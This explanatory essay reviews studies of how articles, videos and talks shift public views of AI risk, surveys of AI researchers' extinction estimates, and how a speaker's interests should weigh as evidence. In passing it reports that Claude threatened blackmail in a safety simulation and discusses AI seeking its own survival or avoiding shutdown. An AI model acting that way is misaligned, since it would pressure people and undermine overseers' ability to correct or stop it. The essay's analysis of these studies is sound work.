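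| What people read | AI's effect on society (higher is better) | Trust in safety testing | Fear of losing control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | +0.13 | +0.18 | −0.29 |
| Language models, plain wording | +0.13 | +0.27 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | +0.10 | +0.16 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | +0.05 | +0.13 | −0.69 |
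| Warnings | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.14 |

The wording made little or no difference. When the researchers combined the data for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. For AI's effect on society, the results were about eight times as probable if the wording had no effect as if it had an effect of roughly the size the researchers had treated as meaningful.

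The warnings lowered readers' average rating of AI's effect on society from 2.25 to 1.85, a tenth of the scale. They also lowered trust in safety testing from 2.17 to 1.85. Readers did not become any more likely to think AI would replace human workers, so the warnings didn't make AI seem more powerful in every way.

Fear of losing control is harder to interpret because the questions changed. Before reading, people said whether humans might come to rely on AI too much, among other things. Afterwards they said whether humans might become unable to turn it off. This claim is more extreme, so it isn't surprising that agreement fell in every group. Hou and colleagues compared the people who read warnings only with their own earlier answers and found the result inconclusive, but agreement fell least in that group. Those readers ended up about 0.2 points more fearful than we would expect from the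 answers of people who read neutral articles about language models.

The same comparison strengthens the other two findings. On the questions about safety testing, trust rose in all four neutral groups and fell only among readers of the warnings. Those readers differed from readers of neutral articles about language models by about half a point, both on safety testing and on AI's effect on society. The groups aren't perfectly comparable, though, because only three of the 100 people given the warnings dropped out of the analysis, compared with 38 of the 200 given the neutral articles about language models.

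The warnings came from several sources and contained facts, opinions and alarming language, so we can't tell which of these moved people. Readers of the warnings also used more human-like language when they later described a chatbot conversation. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but their Bayes factor of 2.67 is below the threshold of 3 they set for even moderate evidence.

### Machines, tools and companions

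Human-like descriptions can have a clearer effect when they make a claim about what AI is. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 people to watch either no video or a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated how far language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired.

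People who saw the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76 out of 7, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. Their average rating for emotional capacities was 2.15, compared with 1.62 for the others, so they still mostly doubted that chatbots have feelings. The researchers found the same effect nine months later with 604 new people.

This doesn't contradict Hou and colleagues. They changed verbs in articles that otherwise contained much the same information, while the companion video was an argument for seeing chatbots as social partners. The two teams also asked different questions. Chen and colleagues measured beliefs about minds and didn't ask about danger. Someone who thinks a chatbot has intentions might fear that it will turn on us, or might trust it as a friend.

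The videos also had little effect on what people did. In the later experiment, participants answered factual questions with help from an AI system, and they agreed with it about 75% of the time whichever video they had seen, though the machine video made them somewhat warier of self-contradictory answers. People who talk about AI differently after a message won't necessarily use it differently.

### An evening at Harvard

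None of these experiments measured anyone's p(doom). *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) came closer, though with a much weaker design. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

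Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. They were asked to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded. Someone might have put the danger at 70% on that assumption but thought the actual risk was lower because they expected governments to intervene. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

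The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, counting each range as its midpoint. Most people (54 of the 89) didn't change their answer, while 29 raised it and six lowered it. People who said they had known less about the subject changed their answers more.

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
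| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject.)

The 12-point rise among relative newcomers comes from nine people who moved by about 20 points each, equivalent to moving up one range in the middle of the scale. A move from 59% to 61% would therefore count as 20 points, while a move from 41% to 59% would count as no change. The fall among experts comes from two people, far too few to show that expertise protects anyone from persuasion.

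The bigger weakness is that there was no control group. People might have raised their estimates because the arguments were good, but they might also have wanted to be polite to the speaker or to agree with the people sitting near them. The survey was anonymous, which would have reduced that pressure but not removed it. Kestin and Soares calculate that their results are 3,734 times more probable if people tended to move upwards than if they were equally likely to move either way. That makes luck a poor explanation, but politeness would also push estimates upwards, so we can't tell from this figure whether people were persuaded or just being polite.

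The audience was also unusual. Its members had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and half or more already put the risk at 40% or above. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 5% on a similar question that didn't assume companies would be unimpeded. People who would never attend such an event might respond differently.

Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study, and Kestin was the moderator. They describe most of the study's limits and report the result for experts, which was unfavourable to the talk. But they had an obvious interest in finding that the talk worked. A stronger study would have randomly assigned half the audience to hear a sceptic and had someone else run the survey.

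Even the evidence for a link with prior knowledge is weaker than it looks, because Kestin and Soares asked people only after the event how much they had known beforehand. Someone who had just changed her mind might conclude that she had known very little.

### Feeling surer

Average confidence at Harvard rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and the share who felt very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%. Relative newcomers gained the most, 0.8 points. People who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that these people had really changed their beliefs.

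People can become more confident in their answer without learning anything that changes it. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, people who saw any of the three videos were more confident in their ratings than those who saw none (4.95 against 4.47 out of 7), although the two groups' average ratings barely differed. A newcomer who spends an hour hearing about superintelligence also learns that experts disagree about it, so she could reasonably come away more worried and less certain.

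### Making a risk feel close

Many people who accept that AI could be dangerous may still feel that the danger has nothing to do with them. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to make two other risks feel more personal. Their program asks a person about their life, writes the opening of a story in which something goes wrong, and suggests phrases as the person continues it. One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to American science funding and used a story about waiting 14 months to see a specialist. Another, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites.

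The researchers randomly assigned participants to write these stories, read an expert's story on the same subject, or use the program to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. Writing a personal story made the two risks feel 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations closer than reading the expert's story did.

Its effect on policy opinions varied much more. Compared with reading, writing about satellites increased support for protecting them by 0.54 standard deviations, but writing about science funding increased support for it by only 0.16. Compared with irrelevant writing, the effect on science funding was even smaller and not statistically significant. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security. As at Harvard, the effects were generally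 larger among people who knew less about the subject, but this study had control groups.

If this explanation is right, a personal story about an AI disaster would probably have changed more opinions in 2019 than it would after the warnings of September 2026. But these results may not apply to extinction. Participants could work out how a satellite failure would affect them because they know how they pay for shopping and find their way around, whereas much of the disagreement about extinction is over how AI might take control of the world. Some participants found even the satellite story implausible, and one called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable".

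Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that the program could also make an invented danger feel close. Someone who imagines her bank card failing during an attack on satellites may learn how much she depends on satellites, as several participants said they did, but she learns nothing about how likely such an attack is.

### Is a change of mind a distortion?

Nearly all of these studies measure changes of view without showing whether they were distortions. A change is a distortion only if the message doesn't justify it, and most of the messages contained some information. People who read Anthropic's article learned that Claude had threatened blackmail in a simulation and that models from other companies had behaved similarly. Anyone who hadn't known this had a fair reason to trust safety testing less. But these readers saw three warnings and no replies, so they may have moved further than the evidence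 as a whole would support. Nobody knows what the right score for safety testing is, so we can't tell whether they did.

The comparison between human-like and plain wording is an exception. Writing that a model "thinks" adds almost no evidence about how it will behave, so any change in people's views caused by the wording would probably have been a distortion. Hou and colleagues found little sign of such a change. That is mildly reassuring, but they note that their sample may have been too small to detect a slight effect, and that years of exposure to such language might have a larger effect than one sitting.

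Researchers could test whether warnings leave people with accurate beliefs by asking questions with known answers, as the study of competition debaters did. For example, people who had read an article about the blackmail simulations could estimate how often various models made such threats. If their estimates were more accurate than those of people who hadn't read it, they would have learned something. If they consistently guessed too high, the article would have left them with an exaggerated picture, even if every sentence in it was true.

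### One message and years of them

In all these studies, people gave their answers soon after the message, and nobody reported asking them again weeks or months later. Chen and colleagues repeated their experiment nine months later with new participants, which showed that the video still worked but not whether its effect on the first participants had lasted. They also found a hint that such effects fade with experience. Among people who had seen the companion video, those who then used an AI system's answers for eight questions rated language models lower on reasoning and knowledge than those who hadn't yet done so.

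Pew's measure of how concerned Americans are about AI has been almost flat since the summer of 2023, despite many alarming headlines. If each headline moved readers a quarter of a point and the effects lasted and added up, most readers would reach the top of a five-point scale within a few months. The effects may wear off, or reassuring messages may cancel them out. Most people may also have heard the main warnings by the summer of 2023, in which case these experiments measured only the effect of hearing one more.

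Many people had strong impressions of AI long before ChatGPT. In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) surveyed a nationally representative sample of the British public about eight common stories about AI, four hopeful and four gloomy. Only 42% could give a plausible definition of AI, and 25% thought it meant robots. According to Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, a strong majority of the eight stories caused more concern than excitement. At least one of those must have been a hopeful story, so even stories meant to be hopeful can worry people.

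Films are an obvious possible cause of people's worries about AI, but their effect is hard to measure. In a 2016 CBS News survey that Kelley and colleagues cite, only 19% of people had seen none of the listed films about AI, which included *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Those people probably differed from everyone else in age and interests, so comparing the two groups wouldn't isolate the effect of the films. It is also hard to blame news coverage, because an analysis of *New York Times* articles that Kelley and colleagues cite found that coverage of AI had been more optimistic than pessimistic over the years.

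## Do interests explain why experts disagree about AI risk?

If interests drove experts' opinions, experts with different employers, funders and careers would disagree even when they knew the same things about AI. Experts would also tend to change their minds when their interests changed, for example after selling their shares or going to work for a charity.

Neither prediction is easy to test. Staff at AI companies differ from outsiders in what they earn, but also in what they have seen and why they took the job. Following one person through a change of job avoids part of this problem, because her education and temperament stay the same. But people often change jobs because they have changed their minds, so we need to know whether her views changed before or after the move.

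Evidence against the explanation is easier to find. If people with the same kind of employer disagree roughly as much as people with different kinds, employers can't be the main reason for the disagreement.

### The largest survey

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group sent emails to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake.

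In answer to the main question, researchers gave a mean probability of 18.3% and a median of 10% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. Alexander used this survey to argue that people outside the big companies are worried too.

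The previous survey, from 2023, gave different researchers different versions of the question, and it shows that the wording matters. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues describe the survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

| What the 2023 question asked about | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 16.2% | 5% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 14.4% | 5% |
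| The same, because humans can't control advanced AI | 19.4% | 10% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, yet researchers gave the highest probabilities when the question asked about it specifically. The Istanbul forecasts showed the same pattern. Depending on the version of the question, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of such a catastrophe.

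The median for the general question rose from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Many people answer in round numbers, so the median can double when a fairly small group changes its answers. Still, researchers didn't become less worried during a year in which AI became far more lucrative.

People can also get the survey wrong in a direction that suits them. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes Aaron Scher, who works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describing the median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". But the survey question also covered futures in which people survive but are left powerless, and nobody knows how much of the 10% was for those futures.

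This survey is poor evidence of how working at a leading AI company affects people's views on risk. Its authors think staff at those companies are probably under-represented, because their employers now publish less at the conferences the survey drew on. The survey is more useful for showing how much people in similar careers disagree. About half of these published researchers put the risk below 10%, while a quarter put it at 25% or more.

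A small Nordic poll found even wider disagreement. The newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a comparable loss of human control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg said 60% to 80%, while others called the risk low and the evidence very weak. A mathematics professor's salary doesn't depend on which of these views he holds. The three may have influenced one another as colleagues, but three people are too few to tell.

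### Safety researchers, academics and industry

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning, and compared their answers by career. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for four of the statements. In the survey, artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

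| Statement, slightly shortened | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Academics and people in industry gave similar answers in the survey, whereas we would expect a clear difference if working in industry made people complacent. People in industry were the least inclined to call safety work a waste of time. They agreed slightly more than academics that the risks are overstated, but the survey's percentages imply that only about 14 people in industry answered, so that gap could easily be due to chance.

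Only the safety researchers' answers differed clearly from the rest. Their jobs exist because people think AI is dangerous, so interests might explain their answers. But there were probably only seven or eight of them, mostly from one fellowship in Cambridge that also paid for the survey. People who apply for such a fellowship are also presumably worried about AI before they arrive.

Field found two broad outlooks among experts. Some see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems won't have goals of their own, that we can switch them off, and that we should build AGI soon. Others see future AI as an agent that will try to preserve itself and may be impossible to control. Because these beliefs tend to go together, two experts who disagree about whether we can switch AI off probably disagree about much else.

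Field also asked how well the experts knew the ideas behind worries about AI risk. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to seek certain other things, such as its own survival. Of all the experts, 63% had at most heard of the term. "Scalable oversight" means ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Of the experts familiar with that term, 15% agreed that we can always turn a bad AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

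Field suggests that some sceptics don't know the research. That would explain part of the disagreement without appealing to anyone's interests, but the evidence for it is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the danger. Similarly, people who can explain what "Mercury in retrograde" means are probably more likely than average to believe in astrology, but we don't conclude that sceptics of astrology need to read more about it. The most worried experts also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could accuse them of ignorance in return.

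In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to help develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Many of them presumably owned shares that a slowdown could make less valuable, so their support is hard to explain if their financial interests determine their views. But they asked only for the ability to slow down, which is easier to support than an actual slowdown, and we don't know how many of their colleagues declined to sign.

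### What they disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the points where experts' arguments diverge. They used AI models to analyse nearly all of the first 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, which features hours-long conversations with researchers, executives and writers. The models broke each guest's opinions about AI into a conclusion and its supporting premises, including unstated ones. They then compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one, and looked for the disagreements that led to the others.

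For existential risk, 40% of these basic disagreements were about what causes what, 26% were about forecasts, 19% were about present or past facts, and 11% were about values. For example, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable. But LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so that developers can add safeguards as they go, and thinks good AI systems could be used against any that go wrong. Yampolskiy expects AI to start modifying itself, and thinks there is no second chance after a mistake with existential risk.

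Two doctoral students checked 200 of the arguments the models had extracted and accepted 196 without reservation. They didn't check how the models sorted the disagreements, so the percentages deserve less trust than the individual arguments.

These results don't establish that experts have an honest disagreement about how AI works, because Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why anyone holds their views. We would expect motivated reasoning to have the most influence on beliefs about forecasts and causes. An executive who would like AI to be safe can conclude that it is by expecting progress to be gradual, and nobody can yet prove that it won't be. He doesn't have to deny that extinction is bad or get today's facts wrong.

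They also found that guests from industry were less likely to be pessimistic, after allowing for the topic. This fits the interests explanation better than Field's results do. However, Fridman chooses his guests, and he may invite executives because they have products to discuss and professors because they have written books warning about AI.

### Two months of argument

If people on each side were mainly repeating what suited them, or had never heard the best replies, a long and careful discussion might bring them closer. In spring 2023, Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were worried about existential risk from AI and 11 who weren't for such a discussion. The worried people were all experts on AI or existential risk. Most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well in forecasting tournaments.

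Worried and sceptical participants argued for about eight weeks. At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Many participants said that any changes they made weren't due to arguments they heard during the project.

The participants also looked for questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that the answer to one of these top questions would, on average, close only about one point of the 20-point gap.

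They found little sign that the two sides had misunderstood each other or hadn't made an effort. The sides had fairly similar expectations for the years before 2030, and both thought very powerful AI was likely this century. They disagreed more about what would follow. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, that humanity is hard to wipe out, and that such an extraordinary prediction needs stronger evidence than a theoretical argument. The worried participants thought AI more capable than people would be so unlike anything before it that the past was a poor guide.

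Most of the sceptics didn't work in AI, so the industry's money is a bad explanation for why they worried so little. The worried participants had more to lose by changing their minds, since some of them were paid to work on the risk. But even if we ignored the worried participants, we would still need to explain why the sceptics were so much less worried than the AI researchers in the surveys.

The format may also have made people less willing to change their minds. Each person knew which side they were on and spent weeks arguing for it. The competition debaters barely changed their beliefs after an hour of hearing the other side. So interests could have played some part, in the form of pride or loyalty.

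### Base rates and deadlines

People can disagree enormously without any bias if they start from different base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. The sceptic might begin with how rarely a species as numerous and widespread as ours dies out, and start at 0.1%. Someone else might begin with how less capable groups have fared when more capable ones arrived, and start at 20%. (These are illustrations and not anyone's calculation.)

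Suppose both then see the same evidence and agree that it is three times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, the sceptic moves from 0.1% to 0.3%, and the other person moves from 20% to 43%. They have treated the evidence identically and are now further apart. To reach even 20%, the sceptic would need evidence about 250 times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't.

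The deadline in a forecasting question can make people seem to disagree when they don't. If the risk of a catastrophe were 0.3% every year, it would be 3% over ten years, 20% over 75 years and 95% over a thousand. The Forecasting Research Institute's participants disagreed much less when it asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes short of extinction, such as a major fall in population or widespread misery. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance of such an outcome or extinction, and the median worried participant gave 40%.

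A large part of the disagreement would probably remain even if nobody had anything to gain. Interests can still influence which base rate seems natural to someone, because no fact settles which one to use. But debaters on each side had moved by only three or four points after 15 minutes of preparation. Interests would need to have a far stronger effect over a career to produce most of the gap between 0.12% and 20%, even though most of the people involved had no financial stake.

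### People whose interests changed

Geoffrey Hinton joined Google in 2013, when it bought his company, and left in May 2023. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how that would affect Google, and that at 75 he was ready to retire. The timing might suggest that he became worried once Google stopped paying him.

But in March 2023, while he still worked there, he told CBS News that it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity. The reason he gave for changing his mind had nothing to do with his job. He had come to think digital systems might learn better than brains, because many copies of a system can learn different things and share them instantly. His job seems to have affected how much he said more than what he believed.

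For most of his time at Google, Hinton believed that general AI was 30 to 50 years away, which was a more comfortable belief than his later one. Perhaps that was partly motivated reasoning, but plenty of academics believed the same. He was rich and near the end of his career, so money may not have had much influence on either belief. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He added that nobody knows how to estimate it.

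Daniel Kokotajlo is a better test because he had far more to lose. He was worried about AI before he joined OpenAI in 2022, and the shares he later put at risk by resigning gave him a strong reason to decide that the company was being careful. Instead he lost confidence in it and left. (After a public outcry, OpenAI said it wouldn't take back former employees' shares, so he kept his.)

Money clearly didn't control Kokotajlo's beliefs at OpenAI, but his reputation and his organisation now depend on people taking his warnings seriously. He switched to a later forecast just before publishing AI 2027, which is a good sign that he responds to evidence. But he could respond to evidence and still be wrong in the same direction throughout, like the person in the toy model.

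LeCun was unworried as Meta's chief AI scientist and stayed unworried after he left, but his interests changed less than they seem to have, because he left to run another AI company. He told an interviewer that the biggest danger was "capture and centralized control of AI", a convenient belief for someone competing with the largest companies. But he had argued for openly available AI for years before that.

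These people are famous, and newspapers won't cover a researcher who leaves an AI company, gradually stops worrying and takes up teaching. A better study, which nobody seems to have published, would ask hundreds of employees for their p(doom) before and after an event such as Anthropic's share sale, and compare those who owned many shares with those who owned few.

### Who takes which job, and who answers surveys

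Jobs can appear to change people's beliefs when they only sort people. Imagine 1,000 graduates in machine learning, of whom 200 put the risk at 20% and 800 put it at 2%. Half of the worried graduates go into safety research, along with 20 of the others, and everyone else builds AI. The safety researchers would then have an average estimate of 17%, and the builders' average would be 4%. Nobody has changed their mind, and nobody has reasoned badly. (The numbers are invented.)

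Resignations would widen the gap if worried people, such as Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon, are more likely to leave. But some worried people join AI companies to make them safer, which would narrow it. Anthropic's founders were already worried when they started the company. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind who puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk.

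Nanda was one of 12 current and former AI company employees whose interviews the nonprofit Palisade Research published after Coxon's resignation. Another, Geoffrey Irving, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and admitted that those who agreed to take part mostly had something to say and that safety staff were over-represented. The interviews are good evidence that some insiders are frightened, but they don't show how many.

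The AI Impacts surveys began with a much broader list of people, but nine in ten of those invited to the latest one didn't answer. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, thinks critics underestimate the method and wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ* to answer them. Scientific American criticized the 2023 survey in an article titled *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a post about that survey, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calculated that if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond, the 40% of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad would represent only about 20% of all researchers.

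The same assumption would reduce the 51% in the latest survey to about 26%. If unworried researchers were instead three times as likely to respond, the true figure would be about 76%. There is little evidence for either assumption, and even the lower figure would mean that about a quarter of researchers give at least a 10% chance.

Some survey respondents won't give a number. In the Nordic poll, one group of experts said we know far too little to estimate the risk. Averaging everyone else's percentages leaves this group out, so experts as a whole look surer than they are.

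## How much should a speaker's interests change what you believe?

Researchers in Nazi Germany discovered that smoking harms bystanders as well as smokers. Hitler disliked smoking and gave money to an institute that studied its dangers. When Western countries later considered smoking bans, the tobacco industry reminded people of this history, according to *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021). The history was accurate but had no bearing on whether smoke damages a bystander's lungs.

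Rejecting a claim because of its origin is known as the genetic fallacy. People often do this when a speaker profits from being believed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fallacies* gives the example of factory owners who produce studies showing that their pollution is within the legal limits. The studies may be sound even though they suit the owners.

Motives do matter when you have to rely on someone's word. If the owners told you the pollution was fine but wouldn't show you the studies, you would want to know what they stood to gain. TRU Pressbooks' *Fallacies of relevance* makes the same point about trials. A lawyer can reasonably attack a witness's honesty because the jury has to decide whether to trust the witness, but you can judge an argument without trusting the person who makes it.

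Many claims about AI risk combine argument and testimony. If a researcher argues that an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off, you can examine his reasoning without knowing who pays him. If he adds that an unreleased model frightened him, you have only his word. In *The Genetic Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. We can't check its calculations, so our trust in its moves depends on knowing how it produces them.

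A bad origin usually leaves a belief unsupported without showing that it is false. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, points out that even a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers, is right about half the time. To conclude that a belief is probably false, you would need to know that it came from a process that is wrong more often than right. Klement calls such processes "anti-reliable" and thinks they are rare. One of his examples is a teenager determined to believe the opposite of what his parents believe.

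### Putting numbers on a warning

Bayes' rule shows how far a statement should change your mind:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds you gave the claim before hearing the statement, and the posterior odds are the odds you should give it afterwards. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the speaker would make the statement if the claim is true, divided by the probability that he would make it if the claim is false. A speaker's interests affect this ratio because they affect both probabilities.

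Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a new AI system is seriously dangerous. (The numbers here are invented.) The company that built it likes to look powerful, so there is a 90% chance it would warn the public if the danger were real and a 60% chance if it weren't. An employee would lose her job and shares if she warned the public, so there is a 50% chance she would do it if the danger were real and only a 5% chance if it weren't.

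| What happens | Probability if the danger is real | Probability if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Your new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company warns | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% |
| The company stays silent | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 3% |
| The employee warns | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 53% |
| The employee stays silent | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 6% |

(Each row starts again from 10%.)

The company's warning is weak evidence of danger, so it should raise your estimate slightly. If you thought the company would give the warning whether or not the danger was real, the ratio would be 1 and you should stay at 10%. You should go below 10% only if you think a warning is more likely when there is no danger. That could happen if companies with dangerous products kept quiet to avoid regulation, while companies with dull products invented dangers to impress investors. If the company would warn with probability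 0.3 when the danger was real and 0.6 when it wasn't, its warning would lower your estimate to about 5%. But you need evidence that companies behave this way before treating a warning as a sign of safety.

If a company has a strong reason to warn about AI risk, its silence should change your mind more than a warning would, because it would probably stay quiet only if it had nothing to report. Anyone who dismisses companies' warnings as advertising should therefore find such a company's silence quite reassuring.

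The same rule applies to reassurance. Suppose a firm that sells chips to AI companies would call the system safe with probability 0.95 if it were safe and 0.8 if it were dangerous. Hearing the firm call it safe should lower your estimate of the probability that it is dangerous from 10% to about 9%.

The employee's warning looks like strong evidence mainly because of the 0.05, the probability that she would give it if the danger didn't exist. Giving up her job and shares shows only that she is sincere, and the 0.05 has to include every way she might be sincerely mistaken, such as by spending all her time with frightened colleagues. If the true figure is 0.2, the ratio falls to 2.5 and your estimate should rise only to 22%.

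It also matters whether you chose the employee before she spoke. If a company has 1,000 employees, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of resigning with a public warning even when there is no danger, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. News that somebody has resigned this way is therefore much weaker evidence than a warning from a particular person whose judgement you had already decided to trust. The same reasoning applies to people who have left real AI companies, though several resignations would be stronger evidence than one.

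### When several people say the same thing

You can multiply the likelihood ratios of several companies' warnings only if the warnings are independent, meaning that once you know whether the danger is real, knowing that one company warned doesn't help you predict whether the others will. Five independent warnings with a ratio of 1.5 each have a combined ratio of about 7.6, which would raise your probability of the danger from 10% to 46%. If four of the companies are only repeating the first one's report, the combined ratio is still 1.5, and your probability rises only to 14%.

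A speaker adds evidence to a report only if she would have said something different had the original report been wrong. That is probably true of a scientist who repeated the test, but not of someone who read about it in a newspaper.

Speakers can also be dependent without copying one another if they share an incentive. If investors suddenly start rewarding companies for sounding powerful, five companies may all exaggerate in the same month without discussing it. Five investors who own the same shares may likewise all call AI safe.

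### True but selected facts

In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model costs less over its lifetime. The chart may be accurate, but the salesman may have left out charts that favour a different furnace.

The value of a selected fact depends on how many facts the speaker had to choose from. Suppose a dangerous AI model misbehaves in 20% of tests and a harmless one in 5%. A campaigner who wants to alarm you shows you two real cases, and would do so whenever he could find two.

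| Number of tests he chose from | Likelihood ratio | Your new estimate, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 64% |
| 20 | 3.5 | 28% |
| 100 | 1.04 | 10% |

With 100 tests to choose from, a speaker who wanted to alarm you would almost certainly find two in which even a harmless model seemed to behave badly, so those two are almost no evidence that the model is dangerous. A company that wanted to reassure you could just as easily pick two in which a dangerous model behaved well.

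In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) studied speakers who give a decision-maker verifiable facts. They found that a shrewd decision-maker who understands the speaker's interests and knows enough about the subject may get all the relevant information even from a single speaker.

Suppose auditors privately give each AI company a safety grade from A to D, which the company can publish or hide but can't fake. Companies with an A will publish it. Listeners then know that a company hiding its grade has a B or worse, so companies with a B publish theirs to avoid being mistaken for a C or a D. Companies with a C then publish theirs for the same reason, and listeners can conclude that any company still hiding its grade has a D.

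Real listeners are less suspicious than this. In a laboratory game, Jin (2015) found that players with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and tended to withhold it when it wasn't. The other players weren't sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

Silence is also harder to interpret when you don't know whether the speaker has any evidence. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests sometimes give no clear result. He says nothing when he knows his product is poor, so buyers can't tell him apart from a seller who learned nothing. Suppose an AI model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and its maker tests it but publishes only good results. If the test always gave a clear result, silence would mean the model was unsafe. If the test gave no clear result 30% of the time, silence would mean a 77% chance that the model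 was unsafe. If it gave no clear result 90% of the time, that chance would be only 53%.

Listening to rival speakers can help. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between speakers is generally not enough to protect a naive or poorly informed decision-maker, but it can be enough if the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed, because each then has a reason to reveal what the other would hide. Similarly, Vaccari (2023) describes a case in which a decision-maker can rely on two speakers with conflicting interests, provided both are well informed and would lose too much by misreporting to do it. Arguments about AI often don't meet those conditions. A campaigner can't reveal a test result that only an AI company has seen, and neither loses much by being wrong about extinction.

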